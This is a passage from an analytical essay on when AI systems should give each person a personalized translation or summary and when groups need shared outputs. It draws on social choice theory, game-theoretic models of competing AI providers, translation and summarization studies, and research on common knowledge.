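In the feeds example, each person's favourite stays the same whatever the others read. But when people need to coordinate, the best version for one person depends on which versions the others have. Although colleagues who will discuss a report may want different amounts of detail, they lose time if one has read about something another's summary left out.

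An illustrative model makes this trade-off precise. Three colleagues want summaries of 2, 5 and 8 pages. Let aᵢ be the length that person i wants, xᵢ the length they receive and m the mean of the three lengths received. The total loss is

Loss = Σ(xᵢ − aᵢ)² + k Σ(xᵢ − m)²

The first sum measures how far each person's summary is from the length they want. The second measures how much the summaries differ, and k is the weight the group gives to these differences. If k is zero, the colleagues' concerns are private, and each should get their preferred length.

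One common length of 5 pages costs 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. Full splitting, with 2, 5 and 8 pages, removes the first sum and costs 18k. A compromise does better than either whenever k is positive. At the best lengths, a small change in any xᵢ must leave the loss unchanged, which gives

(xᵢ − aᵢ) + k(xᵢ − m) = 0

Adding the three equations shows that m equals the mean of the preferred lengths, which is 5. The solution is therefore

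xᵢ = 5 + (aᵢ − 5)/(1 + k)

Each person's best length moves the same fraction of the way towards the middle. At k = 0.5 the best lengths are 3, 5 and 7 pages. The first sum is 2 and the weighted second sum is 4, so the total loss is 6. At k = 2 the best lengths are 4, 5 and 6 pages, and the total loss is 8 + 4 = 12.

| k | Best lengths | Loss at best lengths | Loss with 5 pages each | Loss with full splitting | Benefit needed to justify one text |
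|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 5, 8 | 0 | 18 | 0 | more than 18 |
| 0.5 | 3, 5, 7 | 6 | 18 | 9 | more than 12 |
| 1 | 3.5, 5, 6.5 | 9 | 18 | 18 | more than 9 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 | more than 6 |
| 5 | 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 15 | 18 | 90 | more than 3 |

The best lengths still differ however large k becomes. A penalty that grows gradually as the summaries diverge is a reason to make them similar, but it cannot justify making them identical. Identical summaries are justified only by a benefit that disappears as soon as any text differs from the others, such as everyone knowing that they all read the same words. If this benefit has a fixed size B, the total penalty is 18 − B for one text and 18k/(1 + k) for the best set of different lengths. The single text is better if B exceeds 18/(1 + k), which is 12 at k = 0.5.

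The colleagues might not need anyone to coordinate them. If each picked a length to minimize their own part of the loss, (xᵢ − aᵢ)² + k(xᵢ − m)², then at k = 0.5 they would settle on 2.75, 5 and 7.25 pages, with a total loss of about 6.19 instead of 6. These lengths are slightly too far apart because nobody considers that an unusual length also moves the mean away from the colleague at the other extreme. The damage was far greater with the news feeds because the effect on others was much larger than the chooser's own gain.

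Minimizing the total loss is itself a way of combining people's preferences. If three people want 3, 5 and 7 pages and share a 5-page text, the first and third lose 3 points each and the second loses nothing. The group could give more weight to someone who badly needs a short text, but the model does not determine how much.

### Preferences about what others read

People can also object to someone else's version when it has no practical effect on them. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that preferences of this sort can set personal freedom against unanimous agreement. His example involved one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, one prudish and one lewd. An AI system can produce as many copies of a disputed text as anyone wants, so there are four possible outcomes. The prude, P, and the lewd person, L, rank them as follows:

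| Rank | P | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither reads it | Both read it |
| 2 | Only P reads it | Only P reads it |
| 3 | Only L reads it | Only L reads it |
| 4 | Both read it | Neither reads it |

P does not want to read the text, but would rather read it than have L read it. L wants to read it, but would be even happier if P had to read it.

Now suppose that the group accepts two principles. Each person decides whether they themselves read the text, and if both people prefer one outcome to another, the group does too. These principles produce a cycle:

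- If P does not read the text, L prefers to read it. By L's right to decide, "only L" ranks above "neither".
- If L does not read it, P prefers not to read it either. By P's right to decide, "neither" ranks above "only P".
- Both people prefer "only P" to "only L", so by unanimity "only P" ranks above "only L".

The fourth outcome, "both", does not solve the problem. If L reads the text, P prefers not to read it, so "only L" ranks above "both". Every outcome therefore has another ranked above it, even though the versions can be combined in any way and neither person's reading deprives the other of anything.

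The cycle depends on both people caring more about the other's reading than about their own. If P disapproved of L reading the text but would hate reading it even more, P would rank "only L" above "only P". The two would then no longer share any preference that conflicts with their rights, and "only L" would rank first. P would still prefer a ban, but the group could respect both principles.

One response to the paradox is to discount preferences about other people's lives. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), called these external preferences and objected to counting them alongside people's preferences about their own lives. If only each person's wishes about their own reading count, L reads the text and P does not. But both would prefer that P read it and L not, so the group overrides a preference they share. Meddling is also hard to separate from concern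 about harm. The colleague who objects to inflammatory news feeds has a preference about what others read because their reading affects how they treat her. A developer who ignored every preference about other people's outputs would ignore hers too.

Another response treats rights as control over certain decisions. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people exercising their rights settle some features of the world before any collective ranking begins. On this view P decides whether P reads, and the group doesn't rank outcomes that differ only in that respect. This removes the cycle, but P and L still end up with "only L", which both rank third. The group must also decide which matters each person controls. An AI provider makes such a decision for all its users when it chooses which restrictions they may switch off.

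P and L could also trade their rights away. If P promises to read the text and L promises not to, they reach "only P", which both prefer to the result of deciding separately. In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard developed a theory of rights that people can waive. But both P and L would be tempted to break their promises, since P would rather not read the text and L would rather read it whatever P does. Enforcing the deal would mean monitoring what they read in private, which an AI provider with access to their accounts could do easily, but this would greatly reduce their privacy. A market in such promises would also encourage people to invent objections to what others read so that they could demand payment for dropping them.

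### A simulated universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) asks how a superintelligent AI could serve people whose values conflict, assuming that researchers will learn to extract each person's values accurately. He proposes an extreme form of splitting, in which every person gets a simulated universe that the AI continually adjusts to them. Someone could be a king in their universe, or live selfishly among altruists. The other inhabitants could be characters without consciousness, so no real person would have to be the king's subject.

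Yampolskiy claims that giving each agent a private universe would be better for every possible agent except those who want other agents' values served less well. He excludes them because a private universe cannot satisfy someone who wants others to suffer or be denied what they want.

This exception is too narrow. P may wish L well and believe that L would be better off without the disputed text. P's complaint is about what L's universe contains, so no improvement to P's universe will resolve it. A simulation could deceive P into believing that L had given up the text, and Yampolskiy suggests that users should probably forget that they are in a simulation. But P wants L to stop reading the text, and L would still be reading it.

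People who want real company are another problem for the claim. A simulated friend may be indistinguishable from a real one, but someone who cares whether the friend is real has a preference about more than their own experience. Yampolskiy would let people visit one another's universes, or share one if they can find values that satisfy them all. He acknowledges that a shared universe would fit each of them less well, and recommends giving them a way to "divorce". People sharing a universe would have to agree on what it is like, so the aggregation problem would return on a smaller scale.

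The universes would also run on shared physical resources. Yampolskiy cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of efficiently simulated universes. Demand could still grow to meet that supply, because Yampolskiy suggests copying people at different points in their lives and giving each copy its own simulation. If everyone may do this without limit, no fixed supply is enough, and somebody has to set quotas.

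A superintelligence would allocate these resources in the physical world and would have to protect the machines from sabotage by people determined to interfere with others. Yampolskiy lists both tasks as unsolved problems. The superintelligence would follow the same rules for everyone, and no one could escape them by entering a simulation. Yampolskiy concedes that personal universes might become part of a larger hybrid scheme.

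### Competition between AI providers

A more recent argument for personalization does not assume anyone builds a well-intentioned AI. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can serve users with different preferences when every AI provider has its own agenda. For example, a drug manufacturer might offer doctors an AI adviser that favours its own products.

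In their model, each provider first commits to a policy for conversations with users. Each user then picks a provider, talks to its AI and takes an action, such as prescribing a drug. A user's utility, uᵢ(aᵢ, y), depends on her own action aᵢ and the state of the world y, such as which drug works best, while the providers care about the actions of all users. A provider can commit to a different policy for each user in the personalized version of the game, but must offer everyone the same policy in the anonymous version.

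The main theorem assumes that a provider's interests are a sum of separate interests in each user's action, and that each user's utility is a weighted sum, without negative weights, of the providers' interests in that user. No single provider has to share the user's goals. Then, in every equilibrium of the personalized game, each user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser that knows only what all these providers know. An equilibrium is a situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own policies.

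The proof is by contradiction. If some user did worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, any of the providers could offer her that adviser's policy. She would switch to it, and no other user's behaviour would change. Since the providers are in equilibrium, none of them can gain from making the offer, so her new action would serve none of their interests better than the old one. But her utility is a weighted sum of those interests, so she would not gain from switching either, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse.

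Without personalization, the guarantee fails. Collina and colleagues construct a game with two providers and two users. In a version with specific numbers, the users must identify which of ten equally likely states is the true one. A correct answer is worth 0.9 to a user, abstaining is worth 0.1, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. A blind guess is worth 0.09 on average, so an uninformed user abstains. Both providers know the answer. The first gains 1/3 if user 1 answers correctly and 2/3 if user 2 abstains, while the second prefers that user 1 abstain and user 2 answer correctly.

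If a provider has to tell both users the same thing, revealing the answer lowers its payoff from 2/3 to 1/3. Both providers can therefore stay silent in equilibrium, which leaves each user with 0.1. With personal policies, which let a provider tell each user something different, the first provider gains by informing user 1 and the second by informing user 2. This competition raises each user's payoff to 0.9 but leaves each provider with 1/3, less than the 2/3 it gets when both stay silent.

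In the personalized game, a newcomer also cannot weaken the guarantee for existing users. A common policy can leave them worse off. In another example, a single provider with a common policy wants a newcomer to remain uninformed, so it stops disclosing the answer to anyone, and the original user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

The theorem relies on both conditions for a separable choice. Providers can offer any combination of policies, and a user's utility, uᵢ(aᵢ, y), doesn't depend on what other users do. Collina et al. use this independence directly to show that newcomers do no harm. The theorem therefore doesn't cover P and L, or the colleagues with the news feeds. Competition might even make matters worse for the colleagues, because a provider that offered only calm feeds would lose each of them to a rival that offered an inflammatory one.

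The assumption about providers' interests is also restrictive. It fits a company that earns the same amount from every sale, but is less suited to a political campaign that needs a majority, because the value of persuading one voter depends on how many others the campaign has already persuaded.

Collina and colleagues tested their assumptions about preferences against the answers that demographic groups and language models gave to opinion surveys. They treated the groups as users and the models as providers, and measured a group's utility from an answer by the share of its members who chose it. Weighted combinations of the models' answers approximated the groups' preferences well, and the fit improved with more models, although some groups were harder to match than others. The models were not competing for users, so the test does not show what would happen in a real market. The test also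 assumes that people care only about what their own assistant says. The surveys recorded people's own opinions on topics such as gender, health and the economy, and the measure of utility leaves out what a person would want somebody else's assistant to say.

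## Translations and summaries made for each person

Live translations and personal summaries are the outputs best suited to splitting, because they nearly meet both conditions for a separable choice. The system can combine any French version with any Korean one, and the French listener has little reason to care how it phrases the Korean. A translation also cannot change what the speaker has already said, and a summary cannot change the transcript of a finished meeting. People only hear or read these outputs, whereas anyone who edits the joint proposal changes it for the whole group.

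This description fits a lecture better than a conversation. In a conversation, if a Korean participant answers a question that the system mistranslated, everyone hears her answer, and it goes into the transcript.

### How live translation works

When several people talk at once, a translation system first has to separate their voices. *Spatial Speech Translation* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes headphones that do this with a microphone at each ear. The software divides the space around the wearer into 36 directions. For each direction, a neural network outputs either the speech coming from there or silence. Echoes can make one speaker seem to be in several places, so the software then discards near-duplicates.

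The remaining steps are to turn the speech into text (speech recognition), translate the text, and read the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. A system that does these one after another is called a cascade. Misiunas and Ablavatski (2025), in *Real-time speech-to-speech translation*, put the delay of earlier cascades at four to five seconds. Their model at Google translates audio directly into audio and runs about two seconds behind the speaker, plus computing time. A longer delay would improve its translations, because the model would have more of the sentence to work from. Direct models have not replaced cascades, which performed best in the simultaneous translation contest at the 2025 IWSLT conference, according to *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026).

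According to Microsoft's support page, Teams converts speech in any language into English text, then translates that text into each listener's language. When a Korean participant speaks, the French and Japanese listeners therefore hear translations of the same English sentence. Both listeners get any mistake in that sentence, and both miss anything English doesn't express, such as the difference between a polite and a familiar "you".

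### What each listener can set

Listeners can choose a language and how loudly they hear the original voice under the translation. The vocabulary could also vary by listener. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) points out that human interpreters use terms that suit their audience, whether academic, political or casual. However, an interpreter has to address the whole audience in the same way, while an AI system could explain a legal term to an engineer and leave it unexplained for a lawyer.

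People also disagree about delay. When Chen and colleagues let ten listeners compare several delays, five preferred three seconds, three preferred four, one preferred two, and one wanted to wait until the speaker had finished. Most reported that with a one-second delay, half a sentence often came out wrong.

However, one listener's translation delay slightly affects everyone else, because people take turns to speak. Teams shows a sign asking participants to wait until everyone has finished listening. If they do, the next person speaks only after the slowest translation ends. In a meeting with 60 turns, one listener who switches from a two-second to a four-second delay can make the meeting two minutes longer for all twelve people.

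The choice of voice can also cause conflict. In Teams, the speaker decides whether listeners hear an imitation of her own voice or a standard one. A listener might prefer the imitation because it makes clear who is talking, but the speaker may not want her voice used for a translation she cannot check.

### What meeting products offer

The main meeting products now let people choose their own translation. Zoom (2026) introduced a voice translator in July 2026 with five languages, and participants pick the one they want to hear without coordinating with anyone. Google (2026) opened speech translation in Meet to business customers in January, at first only to and from English. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* announces a version with more than 70 languages and over 2,000 language combinations in one meeting, starting with a private preview for selected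 businesses. People who join through meeting-room hardware can listen to translations, but Meet does not translate what they say, according to Google's *Learn about Speech Translation*.

Microsoft describes two translation modes for Teams. In simultaneous mode, which it recommends for presentations, each listener hears the meeting in one of ten languages while the speaker keeps talking. In consecutive mode, which it recommends for discussions such as negotiations, the speaker pauses and everyone hears the same translation. Consecutive mode handles only two languages at a time and makes the meeting longer, but it lets a bilingual participant immediately correct a mistranslation that they usually would not have heard in simultaneous mode.

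### How accurate the translations are

Separating the voices makes translation much more accurate. Chen and colleagues played two French recordings at once through loudspeakers and asked 29 people how well the English translation kept the meaning, on a scale from 1 (very different) to 4 (very similar). The average rating rose from 1.15 without separation to 3.37 with separation and a standard voice, or 3.24 with separation and an imitation of the speaker's voice. The clips lasted only seconds, so the ratings are weak evidence about whole meetings.

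*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) used longer material to compare five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters (14 professionals and 12 advanced students). All translated from English into Chinese. The material was two parts of a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and two parts of an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Two expert raters recorded a major error when the output lost or distorted a key message, and counted five minor errors as one major error.

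| Text | Errors of the best system | Human interpreters it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, part 1 | 7.0 | 22 of 26 |
| Speech, part 2 | 7.0 | 21 of 26 |
| Interview, part 1 | 14.4 | 3 of 26 |
| Interview, part 2 | 14.4 | 10 of 26 |

Two of the five systems did worse than every human on all four texts. Most meetings sound more like the interview than the speech, so the lower half of the table is the better guide to them. The evidence is limited because Ding was one of the two raters, ran each system only once per text and did not measure delay. The systems date from February 2026, so newer ones may do better.

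Humans and machines also made different kinds of mistakes. In the first part of the interview, the machines averaged 12.8 major errors of meaning or logic, compared with 4.0 for the human interpreters. The interpreters coped with pressure by leaving things out, averaging 3.1 major omissions to the machines' 0.8. An omission leaves a listener knowing less than the others, while a distorted sentence leaves them believing something different, usually with no way to tell.

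### How a system writes a summary for one reader

A summary has to leave out most of a meeting, which a translation does not. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, describe a system that chooses what to keep in five steps:

1. A language model extracts facts from the transcript, each with the context needed to understand it. A second pass checks them against the transcript and corrects about 5 per cent.
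2. The model answers nine questions about the reader, using a profile of their role, expertise and interests. It then selects facts in the light of its answers.
3. It labels each remaining fact as a decision, action item, insight or context, and scores its relevance from 1 to 10. Decisions get 9 or 10.
4. It arranges the facts in an outline and writes the summary from them, without adding anything else.
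5. A reviewing model counts the errors in the draft and asks for a revision if there are too many.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters for a group because the system filters the facts by the reader's profile before scoring them, so it can drop a decision that would have scored high enough to keep. The final review is also lenient enough to pass a draft with three factual errors and no other faults.

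Kirstein and colleagues compared this method with simpler prompts that tell the model who the reader is. On a five-point scale where lower is better, problems with the reader's level of knowledge fell from 2 to 1, and problems with the reader's goals fell from 3 to 2. A language model gave these scores, which correlated well with those of human annotators (0.76), though the annotators had not taken part in the meetings. The scale rates how well one summary serves one reader, so it cannot show whether two readers come away with different decisions.

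In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2023) studied summaries of people's own meetings. Seven Microsoft employees tried a short list of highlights and action items, and a chronological record divided into chapters with the transcript underneath. Participants preferred the highlights for a quick overview and for sharing key decisions, and the chapters for understanding the discussion. They wanted the system to pick out the notes that mattered to them personally, but they also wanted a document the group could work on together to reach consensus. Their reasons for adding or editing text were consistent, while their reasons for deleting it varied widely. This may be because colleagues agree more easily about what is wrong with a sentence than about which sentences to cut, but seven people at one company are too few to establish much.

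Microsoft Teams offers both personal and shared summaries. Users can write their own templates, which can remove sections or change the tone, and Teams applies them to later meetings in the same series. The video recap is the same for everyone with access to it, according to UC Today's *Microsoft Teams is getting a dedicated meeting recap app this month*.

### One decision in three summaries

Suppose a company plans to launch a product in April. A meeting decides that the launch moves to May unless the legal team approves by Friday. An AI system then writes three summaries:

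- For the engineer: "Keep the April version on schedule. The launch moves to May only if the legal team has not approved it by Friday."
- For the lawyer: "Your team has until Friday to approve the launch. Without approval, it moves from April to May."
- For the salesperson: "The launch is moving to May. Customers who expect it in April will need a new date."

Each sentence is defensible. May is the new date unless the legal team acts, and a salesperson's profile is more likely to mention customers and dates than legal reviews. A system like the one Kirstein and colleagues built, in which each fact should express only one idea, could easily produce this omission. If the first step split the decision into "the launch moves to May" and "the legal team must approve by Friday", the second step might drop the legal deadline as irrelevant to sales. The context attached to each fact should prevent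 this, but only if the model includes the condition in it.

On Wednesday, the salesperson tells customers that the product will launch in May. The three people are now acting on different decisions:

| | Legal team approves by Friday | Legal team does not approve by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date the meeting decided on | April | May |
| Date the engineer prepares for | April | May |
| Date the lawyer expects | April | May |
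| Date the salesperson gives customers | May | May |

If the legal team doesn't approve, nobody notices that anything went wrong. If it does, the product appears a month before customers expect it.

### Two tests for views

The example suggests a first test, which is whether every claim in a view follows from the source. The salesperson's summary fails this test if we apply it strictly, because "the launch moves to May unless the legal team approves" does not imply "the launch moves to May".

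With a small change, the salesperson's version would pass the first test. It could say, "The meeting discussed moving the launch to May." This is true, but the salesperson might still write to customers on Wednesday. A blank page would also pass, since it makes no claims. A second test is therefore needed to check that every version includes anything people will act on together.

Let S again be the source and xᵢ the view that person i receives, and let C be the set of points on which the group will act together. The tests then require that

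- S implies every claim in xᵢ, and
- xᵢ implies every point in C.

Within these limits, the system can adapt each view freely. The second test requires the same content but allows different wording. For example, the salesperson's summary could say, "The launch moves to May unless the legal team approves by Friday, so wait until then before giving customers a date."

A complete and accurate translation automatically passes both tests, so the case for splitting is stronger for translations than for summaries. With summaries, someone has to decide what belongs in C. If C contains everything important, the summaries become nearly identical, and if C is empty, the problem in the example can recur. A workable rule is to include a point if someone who missed it might upset other people's plans. Participants can still disagree about borderline points, and because they all share one C, settling those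 disagreements is a small aggregation problem.

The first test also requires that the source still exist. Microsoft's *Intelligent meeting recap available without saving transcript* (2026) describes a Teams option that generates a summary without keeping the transcript. This may reassure people who dislike a permanent record, but nobody can check the summary against the transcript. When Teams translates a meeting, the recording and saved transcript contain only the original language, so participants can check what a speaker said but cannot recover the translation a listener heard.

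### Why groups keep minutes

Members of many boards and committees take personal notes to remember what mattered to them, but the group also keeps minutes so that it can settle what it decided when people's memories or notes differ. Typically a secretary drafts the minutes, the members correct them, and the group approves the result.

Minutes also make mistakes easier to catch. Nobody corrected the salesperson's summary because nobody else saw it. If all three colleagues had reviewed the same sentence about the launch, the lawyer would probably have noticed the missing condition. Minutes can also let members know that the others have read the same decision, which private summaries cannot do even when they match.

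Since the minutes are a shared outcome, the group may have to negotiate them. Its members might disagree about whether the deadline is Friday morning or Friday evening, or whether conditional approval counts, and the minutes can record only one answer. If the minutes are legally binding, the group may also have to agree which language version prevails.

But few sentences need this treatment. An AI system could ask the group to approve the decisions, put them at the top of every personal summary in the reader's language, and personalize the rest. This might have satisfied the employees in the study by Asthana and colleagues, who wanted both personal highlights and a document for reaching consensus.

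### Would better models solve the problem?

The salesperson may simply have received a bad summary, and better models could plausibly stop making errors of accuracy. In the second part of the prepared speech, Ding and her fellow rater traced four of the best system's five major errors to speech recognition, which developers can improve. In the first part of the interview, speech recognition accounted for only 18 per cent of the same system's major errors. Ding suggests that the stronger systems struggled there with context beyond the sentence. That may be harder to fix, but better models could make progress on it too.

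Summaries would still differ in what they leave out, even if all of them were accurate. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk contains 9,000 words, so a 300-word summary has room for one word in thirty.

A better model might also be better at choosing what to tell each person. It could work out that the salesperson needs to know the legal team's deadline, because giving customers the wrong date would embarrass him. That would probably be enough in the launch example.

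Serving each reader's own interests is not enough when a point matters mainly to other people. Suppose the meeting also agrees that nobody will discount the current product before the launch, because the finance officer is counting on the revenue. The salesperson earns a commission on every sale and would rather not read this. A model that serves only him has no reason to include it, and he could use a template to remove financial matters from all his summaries. The model would then be doing what its reader asked. The finance officer has a stake in what his summary contains, so she needs a rule that keeps the decision in it and that he cannot switch off.

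## What is lost when people do not know they saw the same thing

Suppose such a rule works, and every summary of the meeting includes the decision not to discount the current product. Two salespeople, Maria and Tom, each read the decision in their own summary. If both hold the price, each earns 10 points in commission. If only one holds it, that person earns nothing because customers buy from the other. Discounting earns 6 points whatever the other person does. Maria should therefore hold the price only if she thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that Tom will, and Tom is in the same position.

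Maria and Tom both know about the decision, but Maria cannot see Tom's summary. For all she knows, the system left the decision out and he will discount. Even if she is sure that he read about the decision, he may doubt that she did and discount for that reason. Neither would have these doubts if the chair had announced the decision while both were listening.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Even when personal summaries are accurate and include every point on which people will act together, they can leave each reader knowing those points without knowing that the others know them too.

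### When confirmed messages are not enough

Maria and Tom could try to remove their doubts by email. But *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even many confirmations can leave two people in a very different situation from having common knowledge.

His reasoning also works with Maria and Tom's payoffs. Suppose only Maria attended the meeting, and Tom doesn't know whether it froze the price. If there was no freeze, holding the price earns nothing. Tom puts the chance of a freeze at 49 per cent, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof*. If there was a freeze, Maria's computer emails Tom's, which automatically confirms receipt. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does, so on average 99 get through.

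The first email tells Tom about the freeze. The second tells Maria that Tom knows, and the third tells Tom that Maria knows he knows. Yet two perfectly rational people would discount however many emails arrived:

1. If Tom receives nothing, there is about a 99 per cent chance that there was no freeze, so he discounts.
2. If Maria gets no confirmation, either her email or Tom's reply went missing. Her email is slightly more likely to be the missing one (50.25 per cent), because Tom could reply only if it arrived. If it did go missing, Tom discounts, as in step 1. Holding the price therefore earns Maria at most 10 × 0.4975, or 4.98 points on average. She discounts and earns 6.
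3. If Tom receives the first email but nothing after it, either his confirmation or Maria's next email went missing. The odds are the same as in step 2, and if his confirmation went missing, Maria discounts. Tom therefore discounts too.
4. The same argument applies to Maria after she receives one confirmation, to Tom after he receives two emails, and so on without limit.

Whoever sends the last email never learns whether it arrived. If both had heard an announcement together, each could hold the price, expecting the other to do the same, and earn 10. Even with this common knowledge, both would still discount if each expected the other to.

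The result depends on the payoffs. If discounting earned 4 points instead of 6, step 2 would fail, because Maria might earn up to 4.98 by holding the price. Confirmations are therefore least adequate when acting alone risks a large loss. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's conclusion to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. Twelve colleagues who discussed the freeze in overlapping groups of three could have the same problem.

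Rubinstein himself called the example paradoxical, and it is hard to imagine Maria still discounting after 50 confirmations. Real people do not reason through that many steps, so we cannot tell from the proof how much they need to know about one another before they act.

### Why public events help

The political economist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies, rallies and popular broadcasts help people coordinate because everyone in the audience knows that others are receiving the same message. He noted that people at many gatherings sit in a circle facing inwards, which lets each person see that the others are paying attention.

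Chwe gives the example of Apple's advertisement introducing the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The computer was incompatible with most others, so it was worth more to a buyer if many other people bought one too. Viewers knew that millions of others were watching the advertisement. A leaflet delivered to every home could have described the computer just as well, but its readers would not have known who else had received one.

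For this to work, people must be able to draw the right conclusion from a public event without thinking through an endless series of thoughts about what others know. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested this with short stories, including one in which two neighbours witness a car crash together. For public events, participants were 87.7 per cent confident on average that the characters knew about the event, and still 72.5 per cent confident in statements with six layers of one character knowing what the other knows.

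In another version, Sally hears about the crash from a roommate, who mentions that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she knows. Participants rated deeply layered beliefs much lower in such stories, but they still judged beliefs of any depth to be justified 23.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent for public events. People who make this mistake may assume that a colleague has read something because they have read it themselves. Personal summaries can therefore go wrong in two ways. Maria might discount because she doubts that Tom saw the decision, or she might hold the price alone because she wrongly assumes that he did.

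### Private and public messages in experiments

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues studied what people do in a situation like Maria and Tom's. Participants played butchers and bakers in an online game, where each could work alone for a small but certain profit or try to earn more by combining the butcher's hot dogs with the baker's buns. According to Pacific Standard, 1,033 people took part across four experiments.

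The researchers varied what players knew about the benefit of working together. Some knew about it privately, without knowing what their partner knew. Others knew that their partner knew too, and a third group also knew that their partner was aware of this. In the last condition, a loudspeaker announced the information to both players, making it common knowledge. According to the rounded figures Thomas gave in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15 per cent of players tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge.

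The rise from 15 to 50 per cent may only show that people want their partner to have the information. The further rise to 85 per cent is better evidence of what personal summaries put at risk, because players with shared knowledge already knew that their partner had been told. The players could not talk to each other, but Maria could phone Tom. A call would work better than email because both would be on the line when they agreed.

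A field experiment in 2013 compared public and private delivery of the same message. A researcher working with UNESCO's office in Mexico produced an audio soap opera for San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,470 people. The 57-minute programme followed a loving husband who becomes violent, and it told listeners that people in the village considered beating women wrong. The village loudspeaker broadcast it once, but hills kept the sound from some areas. The organizers invited some households within reach of the loudspeaker to listen together at a community meeting. They gave some households outside its reach the same programme on CD and hinted that nobody else was getting it.

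Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households. The table compares people invited to the meeting with people who received the CD.

| Outcome | Difference for those invited to the meeting |
|---|---|
| Signed a petition for a support group on violence against women | 20 percentage points higher |
| Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | 20 percentage points higher |
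| Would teach children that men and women share housework | 16 percentage points higher |
| Combined index of attitudes and actions | 0.45 standard deviations higher |
| Expected violence to decline | 0.42 to 0.48 standard deviations lower |

The CD had no detectable effect compared with hearing nothing, although it contained every word of the broadcast. The last row shows that public information can also discourage people. The programme may have taught listeners how common violence was as well as how many people opposed it.

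Terrain determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so access was not randomised, although households in the two areas were similar on the available measures. Only about a quarter of the invited households attended the meeting, and many others probably listened from home. People may also have discussed the programme afterwards, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of common knowledge from that of conversation.

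Both experiments are indirect evidence about AI outputs, because they varied how people received a message, whereas personalization also varies what it contains. A direct test would need three sets of groups. In the first, everyone in a group would get the same AI summary and know that the others had it too. In the second, everyone would get that same summary without knowing this. In the third, each person would get a different summary. Comparing the first two would show how much common knowledge matters, and comparing the last two would show the effect of different content.

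### The rule that everyone sees the same screen

Software designers faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when they began to build programs for meetings where several people used computers at once. In *WYSIWIS Revised* (1986), Stefik, Bobrow and colleagues describe how they started, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, from a rule called WYSIWIS, short for "what you see is what I see". Under the strictest form of the rule, everyone sees the same text and where everyone else is pointing. The 1987 journal version likens this to a chalkboard in a meeting room.

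A chalkboard makes its contents common knowledge with little effort, since people can see one another looking at it. But a strict version on individual computers is awkward to use. When one person scrolls down, everyone's text moves, and nobody can open private notes. Stefik and colleagues found the rule crucial but too inflexible, because the needs of the group and those of individuals competed for the same display space and meeting time. They relaxed it in four respects:

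- Display space: some windows can be shared while others stay private.
- Time of display: screens need not all change at the same moment.
- Subgroups: a few participants can share a view without the rest.
- Congruence of view: the same material can look different on different screens.

The designers then had to replace some of the information a common view had supplied. For example, their tools greyed out an item while someone was working on it. In later software with relaxed views, people still found it harder to keep track of who else was there and what they were doing.

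Personal AI summaries relax the rule further, since they change which material people see and how it is worded, as well as where it appears on the screen. If Maria says the second point worries her, Tom may think she means the second point in his own summary, which is about something else.

### Did people ever share one picture?

People have always read different newspapers, arrived late at meetings and taken different notes. The chair's announcement also fails to become common knowledge if half the participants are answering email. With personal summaries, more people might even know what the meeting decided, because more may read a summary that suits them.

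Gârbacea warns that shared reality and common knowledge may erode if everyone gets information through a differently personalized system. How much people could lose depends on how much they shared before. But coordination requires less than a shared picture of the world. Maria and Tom need common knowledge of only one decision, and they can lose it even if they never agreed about anything else.

Gârbacea also sees a risk that giving everyone the same model makes opinions more alike. As evidence, she cites an increase of nearly 70 per cent in essays that stayed neutral after "prolonged model exposure". That phrase misdescribes the experiment, in which each participant wrote only one essay. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without a language model, and 55 could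 use one however they liked. Of those 55, 28 wrote most of the text themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among the heavy users than among people without a model. This is a relative increase, such as a rise from 30 to about 51 per cent. The participants decided for themselves how much to use the model, and people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Another language model judged which essays were neutral. The experiment therefore does not show whether using a model changed what anyone believed, and it did not study long-term use.

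A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues gives better evidence that models make texts more alike. They had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions. The models changed it more, and mostly in the same direction. The meaning shifted noticeably even when the models were told only to correct grammar.

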